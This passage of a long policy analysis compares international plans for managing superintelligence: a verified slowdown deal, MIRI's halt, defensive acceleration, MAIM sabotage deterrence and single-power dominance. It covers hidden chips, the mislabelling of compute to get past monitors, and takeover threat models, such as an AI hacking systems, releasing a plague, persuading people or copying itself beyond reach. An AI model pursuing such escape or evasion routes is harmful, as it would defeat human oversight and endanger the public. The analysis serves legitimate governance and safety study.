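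The plan differs from most proposals in two other ways. It would require companies to publish all their AI research, so that foreign governments and outside scientists could spot dangerous methods and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. It would also depend on "mutually assured compute destruction", similar to nuclear deterrence, in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the agreement collapsed.

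### How long the hidden chips would take

China and the United States would each assume the other had hidden some chips. Alexander reports that the authors think a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a decisive strategic advantage, because computing power drives AI progress and the project would have very little of it. New algorithms could leak to the project but new chips could not, so the plan raises capability mostly by adding chips and holds back research on algorithms.

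The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be roughly 3 million. A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes lower figures from the accompanying supplement. With a year's preparation, and assuming the Americans did their part well, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the relevant chips (an 80% interval), with a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000.

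According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so suppose the leading company is one year away when the deal begins. Suppose also that it has a fifth of the world's chips, or 40 million. If research speed rises with computing power to the power α, a hidden project with *h* chips would need

(40 million / *h*)^α years.

When α is 1, doubling the chips doubles the speed. When α is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many chips, perhaps because researchers run out of good ideas to test.

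| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3.7 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 million | 5 years | 10 years | 27 years |
| 500,000 | 9 years | 21 years | 80 years |

"More than ten years" is plausible for the smaller projects, but for the full 1.5% it requires α to be about 0.9 or higher, which is a strong assumption. The relevant comparison is with the chips one company would have used, so the 1.5% is less tiny than it looks as a share of all the world's chips.

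The hidden project would slow further as its chips wore out, because they would be hard to replace, whereas the leading company's supply would have grown during its year. It might also slow if someone noticed it. Other things would speed it up, above all the theft of a finished model. By the mid-2030s, every monitored data centre would contain systems at the level of top human experts, and a thief who got one out could skip most of the work.

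The starting date matters even more than the number of chips. If the leading company were only three months from superintelligence when the deal began, every figure in the table would fall by three-quarters. One author replied in the discussion that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal starts deep into the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Several authors' newer forecasts would put a 2029 deal well into that period.

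It's also hard to count chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Even the highest figure would be less than 1% of the stock in the 2029 scenario, so an estimate of 98.5% isn't absurd. But that estimate depends on governments tracking the chips made between now and then much better than they tracked the earlier ones.

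### Seeing what the chips are doing

Verification requires finding the chips. Inspectors also need to tell a banned training run from ordinary use of an AI model, without learning all of the site's commercial and military secrets.

An agreement to halt or slow AI development would be easier to carry out because chip manufacturing is concentrated. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

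*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey from 1 December, finds that nobody could deploy the technical verification tools today. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and confirm it with inspectors and satellites. The tools would let them switch the data centres back on. Without them, a halt would be far more disruptive, because people would lose the AI services they already use as well as future ones.

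*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the plan, addresses the simpler task of checking how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. In the basic version, companies would log every job they run and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that this version could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If a treaty's monitors did no better, a country could get more computing power by mislabelling work at its declared sites than by hiding 1.5% of its chips. The planned equipment might well do better, but until somebody builds it, how to track where chips are will be better understood than how to check what they are used for.

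### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project calls its method for testing policies scenario scrutiny. The people proposing a policy write out in detail, year by year, how events would unfold if governments adopted it. If they can't write a believable story in which the policy succeeds, or the story has side effects they hadn't mentioned, the policy is worse than it seemed. Military staffs do something similar when they play out a war over Taiwan. *Plan A*, a post on further research (Larsen, 2026), notes that nobody has published a scenario nearly as detailed for any rival plan, which makes hidden contradictions in those plans harder to find.

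The scenario has an unusual rule under which, Alexander explains, America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart America. This makes it a fairly hard test of verification, because it assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could. But it doesn't test whether the United States would adopt the plan or carry it out well.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the president in the AI 2040 scenario, once alarmed, quickly takes charge of private laboratories and commits the country to a decade of inspections. A real president would need Congress for laws and money and the Senate for a formal treaty, and courts might rule for the owners of the data centres. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post added that the scenario omits the possibility of candidates promising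 to nationalise AI companies, which they would have strong reasons to do if voters were frightened of AI and disliked the companies.

The plan is a recommendation, so it can reasonably assume that someone will follow it. But because it requires perfect behaviour for eleven years, it should also cover what would happen if it were followed badly. A second version in which America behaved as naturally as China would be more informative than further detail about the first.

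In the discussion of the scenario, one critic imagines regulators falling behind. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that seems to make its model smarter. The American agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were concerned about a data centre harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, a test suggests that the new models scheme more, and the agency has to persuade the president to confront several other leaders. The critic concludes that regulators could slow research on algorithms by at most a factor of two. Both accounts are invented, but the critic identifies a weakness that the original can avoid by assuming that America has good judgement.

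### More efficient algorithms

MIRI and the AI Futures Project worry that somebody will find a way to build dangerous AI on a few chips, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. MIRI's agreement bans research that could lead to this, whereas the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan makes companies publish it.

Publishing discoveries is meant to make companies spend less on them, because rivals can copy them at once. It also lets outsiders notice danger early and prevents a secret breakthrough from giving one country a sudden lead. Romeo Dean, a co-author, conceded in an interview that transparency alone won't be enough and that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulators, which makes the story about the Indian company a serious objection.

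A critic in the same discussion would rather restrict what researchers share with one another, arguing that most technical progress has come from such exchanges. Another participant asks what happens once inspectors from both governments know how to build superintelligence cheaply. Either government could then build it in secret, and the agreement would survive only if both were too frightened to try. Secrecy would still keep the method from thousands of other people, which might gain valuable time, but outside scientists would find it harder to judge whether a system was safe.

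Controlling hardware may be the better approach. Some critics of the AI 2040 plan would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and estimate that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years. A co-author of the plan replies that this might be as good as AI 2040 or better. The worry is that a small hidden project would matter more when nobody else has much computing power. A less drastic version would keep the industry but tightly limit new chips. It would also address Tom Davidson's objection that AI 2040's growing stock of chips is "dry tinder" that could fuel a much faster race if the deal broke down.

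MIRI's draft partly shares this problem because it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues concede that a country could quickly break out of the agreement, and say they are trading some safety for a plan that governments might accept.

### Reasons to cheat and reasons to stay

A country that secretly built superintelligence might gain an enormous advantage if it could control the result. Fear of misalignment weakens the incentive to try but doesn't remove it. As one participant in the discussion of the AI 2040 plan argues, frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, and each would then be tempted to go slightly above it.

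Both plans therefore depend on a high chance of catching cheats and a heavy penalty for cheating. Inspectors can miss some chips as long as they make a hidden project likely enough to fail that leaders prefer to stay in the agreement. The skilled researchers such a project needs are the hardest part to hide, because they might talk.

The plans offer less to the leaders who would have to sign them than to their citizens. Another critic points out that the AI 2040 deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of the leaders who decide. The best reply is that, without a deal, those leaders would expect to lose the race to America and might lose power altogether. This gives Beijing a better reason to agree than Stalin had in 1946, but only while China is clearly behind. America's lead also gives its leaders a reason to refuse, unless they think winning the race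 would be nearly as dangerous as losing it.

### Who controls the controllers

Either plan would give governments new powers over a technology that they could also use against their own citizens. The chip provisions are milder than they sound, because a register of high-end AI chips would affect ordinary people less than a register of cars. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that a single H100 costs about $40,000, so no phone or ordinary laptop contains anything like it, and that combining many weaker chips works badly.

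MIRI's restrictions on research are a heavier burden. Governments would have to keep track of thousands of scientists and punish some of them for sharing ideas. Scher and colleagues compare this with existing controls on nuclear research, and argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. They are probably right that the present course is worse if the agreement ends as they intend, but a government that grew used to these powers might not want to end it.

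The AI 2040 plan spreads AI more widely, with published research and dozens of companies near the frontier, but decisions about AI would be less evenly shared. Under the AI Futures Project's deal, a training method is banned if most nations consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout", so in practice America and China would decide. A critic who quotes this rule thinks real agreements between equals need something better than a well-informed use of force. The same two countries would run MIRI's Executive Council, so small states would have little protection under either plan if the two agreed on something harmful.

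### How long arms agreements last

Alexander argues against a fifty-year halt mainly because he thinks the deal would probably collapse first. He cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, and the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. MIRI's supporters prefer the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and was extended indefinitely in 1995. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book, draws on that treaty.

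| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice and left |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to now | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | the United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 to now | the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |
| START, then New START | 1994–2009, 2011–2026 | Russia suspended the second in 2023, and it expired |
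| Iran nuclear deal | from 2016 | the United States left in 2018 |

These cases give both sides some support. The two surviving treaties ban weapons that most of their members were not planning to build. The agreements that ended mostly restrained rivals that wanted more military strength, and an AI agreement between America and China would be more like those. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can last for decades without achieving its purpose.

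The record suggests that an agreement lasting a decade is a reasonable hope, while one lasting several decades would be ambitious. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 57% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. At 2% a year, the chances are 80% and 55%.

A shorter agreement is safer only if people can solve alignment before it ends. If that takes thirty years, the AI 2040 plan would reach its handover date with the problem unsolved, and governments would have to extend an agreement they had expected to end. The plan allows for this in principle, since the hold continues until people are very sure that alignment is solved. The agreement would then be about as likely to collapse as MIRI's halt, but with far more capable AI systems already running.

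### What the world would give up

MIRI's proposed agreement would allow today's models and narrow applications but forgo AI's other benefits for as long as it lasted. If AI could have cured major diseases within ten years, a thirty-year halt would lead to a great many preventable deaths.

The AI 2040 plan would give up much less, if its projections hold. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode about it, report that the economy would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Everyone would receive a dividend, rising in the scenario from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander hopes for a cure for cancer by 2035.

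These benefits come from running enormous numbers of systems as capable as the best human experts, so the more benefit the plan seeks, the more danger it accepts. If containment of these systems fails, the deal will have delayed the catastrophe by a few years. Some people might also not want the result. One reader would rather let the models of 2026 spread slowly through the economy over 50 to 100 years than live through mass unemployment, even with a large dividend.

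### The two plans against the five requirements

| Requirement | MIRI's halt | AI 2040 plan |
|---|---|---|
| End state | weak: superintelligence once it is safe, with little on what follows | fairly strong: a described division of authority, though hard to reverse |
| Causal chain | strong as far as the halt, weak afterwards | complete, but long and dependent on AI-made alignment research |
| Actors | partial: assumes leaders will act once they understand the risk | partial: good reasons for China, assumed virtue for America |
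| Assumptions and fallbacks | assumptions stated openly, staged start, no second route to alignment | the best of any plan so far, though the 2029 start may be too late |
| Indicators | good for chips, poor for alignment | good for chips, poor for alignment |

MIRI's low mark for the end state is partly deliberate, because MIRI thinks the first task is to survive and that people with more time will make better decisions about the rest. But the halt is only a waystation in Carlsmith's sense, so its backers need to explain how it makes the next stage easier. One AI 2040 author doubts that enhancing human intelligence could reach most of the population within 30 years, and adds that cleverer people might build superintelligence faster. Without human enhancement or some other answer, MIRI has a strong explanation of how to gain time but says little about how to use it.

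The AI 2040 plan explains what the extra time is for, but it requires many more steps to work. It gets credit for its fallbacks because it includes separate, shorter scenarios for less political will and for a full shutdown, and because the hold can in principle last longer than planned. It doesn't specify what result would justify abandoning progress toward top-human systems and switching to the shutdown. By the mid-2030s, under the plan, governments would be paying their citizens out of the proceeds of those systems, and turning them off would be far harder than declining to build them.

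Neither plan has a trustworthy measure of alignment. An inspector could confirm that nobody had trained above the limit for ten years, but governments would still know little about whether raising the limit was safe. Before the first increase, they could at least agree on which experiments would count as evidence of safety, and let each country's scientists run them on the other's models.

A government can begin preparing before it chooses between the plans, because both require a register of chips, monitoring equipment that rival governments trust, and trained inspectors. Scher and colleagues' staged version starts with this kind of transparency. A government that prepared and then decided against both plans would have lost little.

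## Plans built on defence, deterrence or a single dominant power

A halt or a joint slowdown works only if rival governments sign an agreement and let inspectors in. Three other plans, which all fit Jakobsen's formula, rely less on rivals' consent and more on the balance of power.

| | Defensive acceleration | Deterrence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If… | people develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones | states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence | one government builds superintelligence first |
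| then… | attacks that use AI will keep failing | no state will make such a bid | nobody else will build a dangerous one |
| because… | defenders will stay ahead of attackers | it would expect to lose the project | the winner will be strong enough to stop them |

### Keeping defence ahead

Defensive acceleration builds on differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The idea is to speed up inventions that protect against a danger and delay those that create it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned this into a programme called d/acc in late 2023. The "d" also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic", because Buterin thinks central authorities are often a source of risk themselves.

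Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, considers three ways an AI might take over the world and names a type of defence against each.

| How an AI might attack | Technologies that would help |
|---|---|
| It hacks computers | mathematical proofs that software works as specified, isolated environments for running programs, secure chips |
| It releases a plague | wastewater monitoring, air filters, pocket virus detectors, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make |
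| It persuades people to trust it, or to distrust one another | Community Notes (crowd-written corrections on social media), prediction markets |

Buterin illustrates the second row with a story set in 2042, about a virus that would have been five times worse than Covid if it had emerged twenty years earlier. Air filters already slow its spread. About 60% of people also wear a mask when a detector finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

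As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. If filters halve that number and people's precautions cut the rest by 60%, each case leads to 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks. Filters alone would leave the figure at 2 and precautions alone at 1.6, so the virus would keep spreading either way.

Partial measures can stop an epidemic because a virus doesn't look for the gaps between them, but a superintelligence could. One successful break-in might also let it copy itself beyond anyone's reach, so stopping most of its attempts might not be enough.

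Many of these technologies have no obvious buyer, since clean air and secure free software also benefit people who don't pay for them. Buterin favours quadratic funding, in which a common pool tops up private donations according to how many people give. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each would bring it $10,000, while one person giving $100 would bring it $100. Critics told Buterin that this becomes a popularity contest and underfunds useful software that the public never sees. His newer scheme has jurors compare pairs of projects and uses competing AI models to extend their judgements to the rest.

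Private investors may pay for some of the work. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First set up a programme inspired by Buterin's essay. But the leading projects in vaccines and several other d/acc fields are proprietary, which Buterin thinks makes them harder for the public to trust. Governments have much more money, but he is wary of central planning because it can give control to elites who abuse it. The plan therefore lacks a funder large enough to deploy its many inventions everywhere before superintelligence arrives.

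### Why defence is hard to recognise

Even a generous funder would have trouble deciding what counts as defence. Supporters of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them, have justified it as preparation for pandemics. Buterin notes that government-funded research of this kind may have caused the Covid pandemic. A program that finds software flaws helps defenders who can fix them in time, but it also helps attackers who exploit them first.

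Whether an invention favours defence can depend on who has it and what other weapons they own, and nobody knows either when deciding whether to fund the research. Missile defence may be the clearest example. A shield that stops every incoming missile protects the people under it, but it also lets their government attack others without fear of retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore lists advanced anti-missile technology among the "superweapons" that superintelligence might produce.

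Defence also usually spreads more slowly than attack. An attacker needs one working weapon, whereas defenders have to persuade hospitals, power companies and millions of households to install something. Buterin's most practical suggestion, which addresses this delay, is to make the owners of equipment liable for the harm if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give them a reason to secure it beforehand.

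No step of this plan aligns the leading AI. Buterin wants protections that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He would have developers build AI as a tool that keeps responding to its user, then connect it more and more closely to human brains until superintelligence is a combination of people and machines. That would avoid part of the problem, but only if developers stopped building autonomous agents, which AI companies already use on a large scale.

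Buterin concedes that the plan may be too slow. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only a few years away, in which case people must also slow down the dangerous technologies. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, approved their use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

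This fallback brings back much of the problem that the plan seemed to avoid, because governments would have to agree to put the controls in the chips and accept those bodies' decisions. Buterin himself calls it a stopgap, since whatever needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. When the pause ended, the defences would have to hold against an unaligned superintelligence. There is good reason to think they would help against human criminals and weaker AIs, but little evidence that they could withstand a superintelligence.

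### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It proposed making this threat of sabotage into a stable deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

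MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect ordinary espionage to provide a lot of this information and inspections to add more later. Data centres are easy to find, but the research inside them is much harder to judge. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A spy might obtain documents that Anthropic redacted, but would have to interpret them without anyone to ask.

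States also need some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. MAIM's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary.

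A harder problem is that companies are approaching this line gradually. OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks unaided, while people still do most of the high-level planning. There may never be a day when everyone can see that the research has become autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But both governments would know at once if the grid went down, and they could disagree for months about whether a laboratory had crossed the line.

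The third requirement is that sabotage works. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that these weaknesses will last. Few cyberattacks have had a major impact, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, and AI may soon help companies fix their own security flaws. Better algorithms will also reduce the need for huge data centres. Once quieter methods stopped working, a state's only remaining option would be missile strikes.

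MAIM also discourages states from protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with improving security at AI developers, which Delaney and colleagues favour under almost all of their nine visions. If a foreign government can sabotage a laboratory, it can probably also steal a model from it.

### What the threat has to cost

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that even a believable threat might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let *W* be the value of a successful bid for dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* any further penalty for trying and failing. Leaving aside the cost of running the project, a bid is worth making if

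(1 − *s*) × *W* > *s* × *C*.

If the further penalty *C* is zero, a bid is worth making even when sabotage is 99% likely to succeed. If sabotage works 90% of the time, *C* has to be at least a ninth of the value of winning to deter a bid. If it works half the time, *C* has to be as large as the value of winning, which is enormous for world dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would face more than the loss of its project. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and its defiance would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They want states to set out increasingly severe responses in advance, so that early, limited sabotage serves as a warning. This makes *C* greater than zero. But the most severe response is war, so MAIM deters a determined state only by making war more likely if the deterrent fails.

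It is uncertain whether any state would escalate that far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

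The comparison with nuclear deterrence shows another weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of acting. The strike pays only if the gain from success is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

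Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. The gain has to be greater than 22 if the strike is 90% likely to work (π = 0.9), and greater than 1,000 if it is only 10% likely to work. A country with well-hidden submarines keeps π low, so it can wait in a crisis. A country that loses a race to superintelligence may have no way to retaliate, so waiting is dangerous for it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison because MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, without needing retaliation. That answers the objection as stated, but a state that must act before its rival succeeds has a reason to act early, on poor evidence. They argue, perhaps rightly, that this pressure comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM, which at least adds talks and agreed steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of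 nuclear escalation.

MAIM is meant to gain time and includes no step for aligning an AI. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would last "for some years", until states could move to something easier to verify. Others would have to do the alignment research during those years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments would want AIs that favour their own side and keep rivals in check, and that training for this could make the AIs more inclined to seek power. They can't say whether that would outweigh the benefit of the extra time. MAIM's threat also does little to deter a project that stays below the red line because people still take part in the research, even if they build something they can't control.

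### One power ahead of everyone

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to impose one's will on every rival. Some Americans want their country to gain one before China does. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". As Buterin describes the proposal, the United States would race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits on its computing power.

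An AI Leviathan, named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, would make such limits permanent. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence would use it to stop anyone from building another. The idea resembles Bertrand Russell's proposal for an American nuclear monopoly, though several countries could set up a Leviathan together.

Supporters of racing to win have a serious case. If superintelligence is coming soon and gives its owner control over everyone else, it matters a great deal who gets it, and a democracy may be less likely than a dictatorship to abuse it. Winning would also bring AI's benefits sooner. The winner could enforce a ban without persuading every government to cooperate, the hardest part of a treaty. Supporters also argue that researchers learn more about alignment from studying powerful systems, and could use those systems to do the research, so slowing down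 might not help alignment much.

The most important objection is that the advantage would belong to whoever controls the AI, and possibly nobody would control it. Rapid improvement could put one country far ahead, but it would also give that country's researchers less time to find out whether they were still in control. The advantage might also be smaller than supporters expect. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and spies might steal whatever gave the leader its edge. The leader would then have alarmed every other nuclear power without gaining the ability to stop them.

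An alarmed rival could be dangerous well before anyone won. Rendall and colleagues think a country that is falling behind might let AI make nuclear launch decisions, which the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, is already a likely place for a conflict to start.

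If the plan succeeded, a few people would have more power than any government in history, and nobody outside could remove them. Designers could try to keep the Leviathan under human control, but whoever held that control could misuse it or weaken the ban. Without human control, nobody could correct a mistake in the Leviathan's goals.

### Whether racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use two sets of payoffs to compare the case for racing with their own view. The numbers are only meant to show which outcomes each country would prefer.

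| | Case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the first column, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the second column, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They are right that it is not strictly dominant, but it is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government that looked only at this table would still race.

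Their argument works only if holding back makes the rival less likely to race, which they believe it does. If the rival races with probability *q*, a country's expected payoff is 3 − 2*q* if it races and 3 − 3*q* if it holds back. If the rival would race 90% of the time against a country that races, holding back is better only if it lowers that figure below 60%.

That is a large effect, but not an impossible one. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so if the United States raced to beat China, it could cause China to start racing too. President Trump's statement that September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", gives Chinese leaders a reason to do so.

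A plan built on a single dominant power assumes that the first superintelligence will be aligned before it receives the power to police everyone else. The staff of the winning project would have to align it within a lead that may last only months. A national project could slow down near the end and use its lead to work on safety, as Greenblatt's Plan B suggests, but its supporters would have to decide beforehand when to stop racing. If they expect AI to do the alignment research, they also need a way to check work that people can't test, and the companies' own plans don't include one.

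A misaligned Leviathan would be worse than a failed international halt, because it would leave nobody able to try again, while a halt that collapsed after ten years would have provided ten years for research. Comparing only the chance that the Leviathan is misaligned with the chance that the halt fails therefore favours the Leviathan too much. On that comparison, someone who gives a halt a 70% chance of failing might accept a Leviathan with a 60% chance of being misaligned. The comparison also leaves out the risks of war on the way to a Leviathan and tyranny afterwards.

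### How the three plans score

| Requirement | Defensive acceleration | Deterrence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | partial: defence stays ahead, but nobody knows how far ahead is enough | weak: a standoff meant to last some years | clear, but possibly terrible and impossible to reverse |
| Causal chain | good against human attackers, incomplete against superintelligence | plausible as far as a delay, with nothing after it | short, with alignment assumed at the most important step |
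| Actors | many willing inventors, too few people to pay them | spies and armed forces have reasons to act, but leaders have reasons to protect their projects | good reasons for the leader, none for its rivals |
| Assumptions and fallbacks | admits it may be too slow, and offers a pause on chips | can develop into a verified agreement, or into a war | almost no fallback once rivals are racing |
| Indicators | good for disease and known software flaws, poor for superhuman attacks | good for data centres, poor for autonomous research | good for the size of a lead, poor for alignment |
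| Alignment | tries to do without it | buys time for it | assumes it |

Defensive acceleration scores badly as a complete plan, but it loses the least if its assumptions are wrong. Cleaner air and safer software are worth having even if superintelligence never comes, and they don't frighten other countries. Its supporters could improve their indicators by regularly having the best available AI attack copies of important systems, and publishing how long defenders took to find and repair the damage. If defenders kept taking longer, supporters would know that defence was falling behind and could press for the pause on chips while there was still time to arrange it.

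Deterrence could help an agreement get started, because states that can already damage one another's projects have a reason to prefer inspections. Deterrence is much harder to combine with dominance. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's national project to reach superintelligence first, so a government that supported both MAIM and such a project would be giving its rivals a justification for attacking its own data centres.
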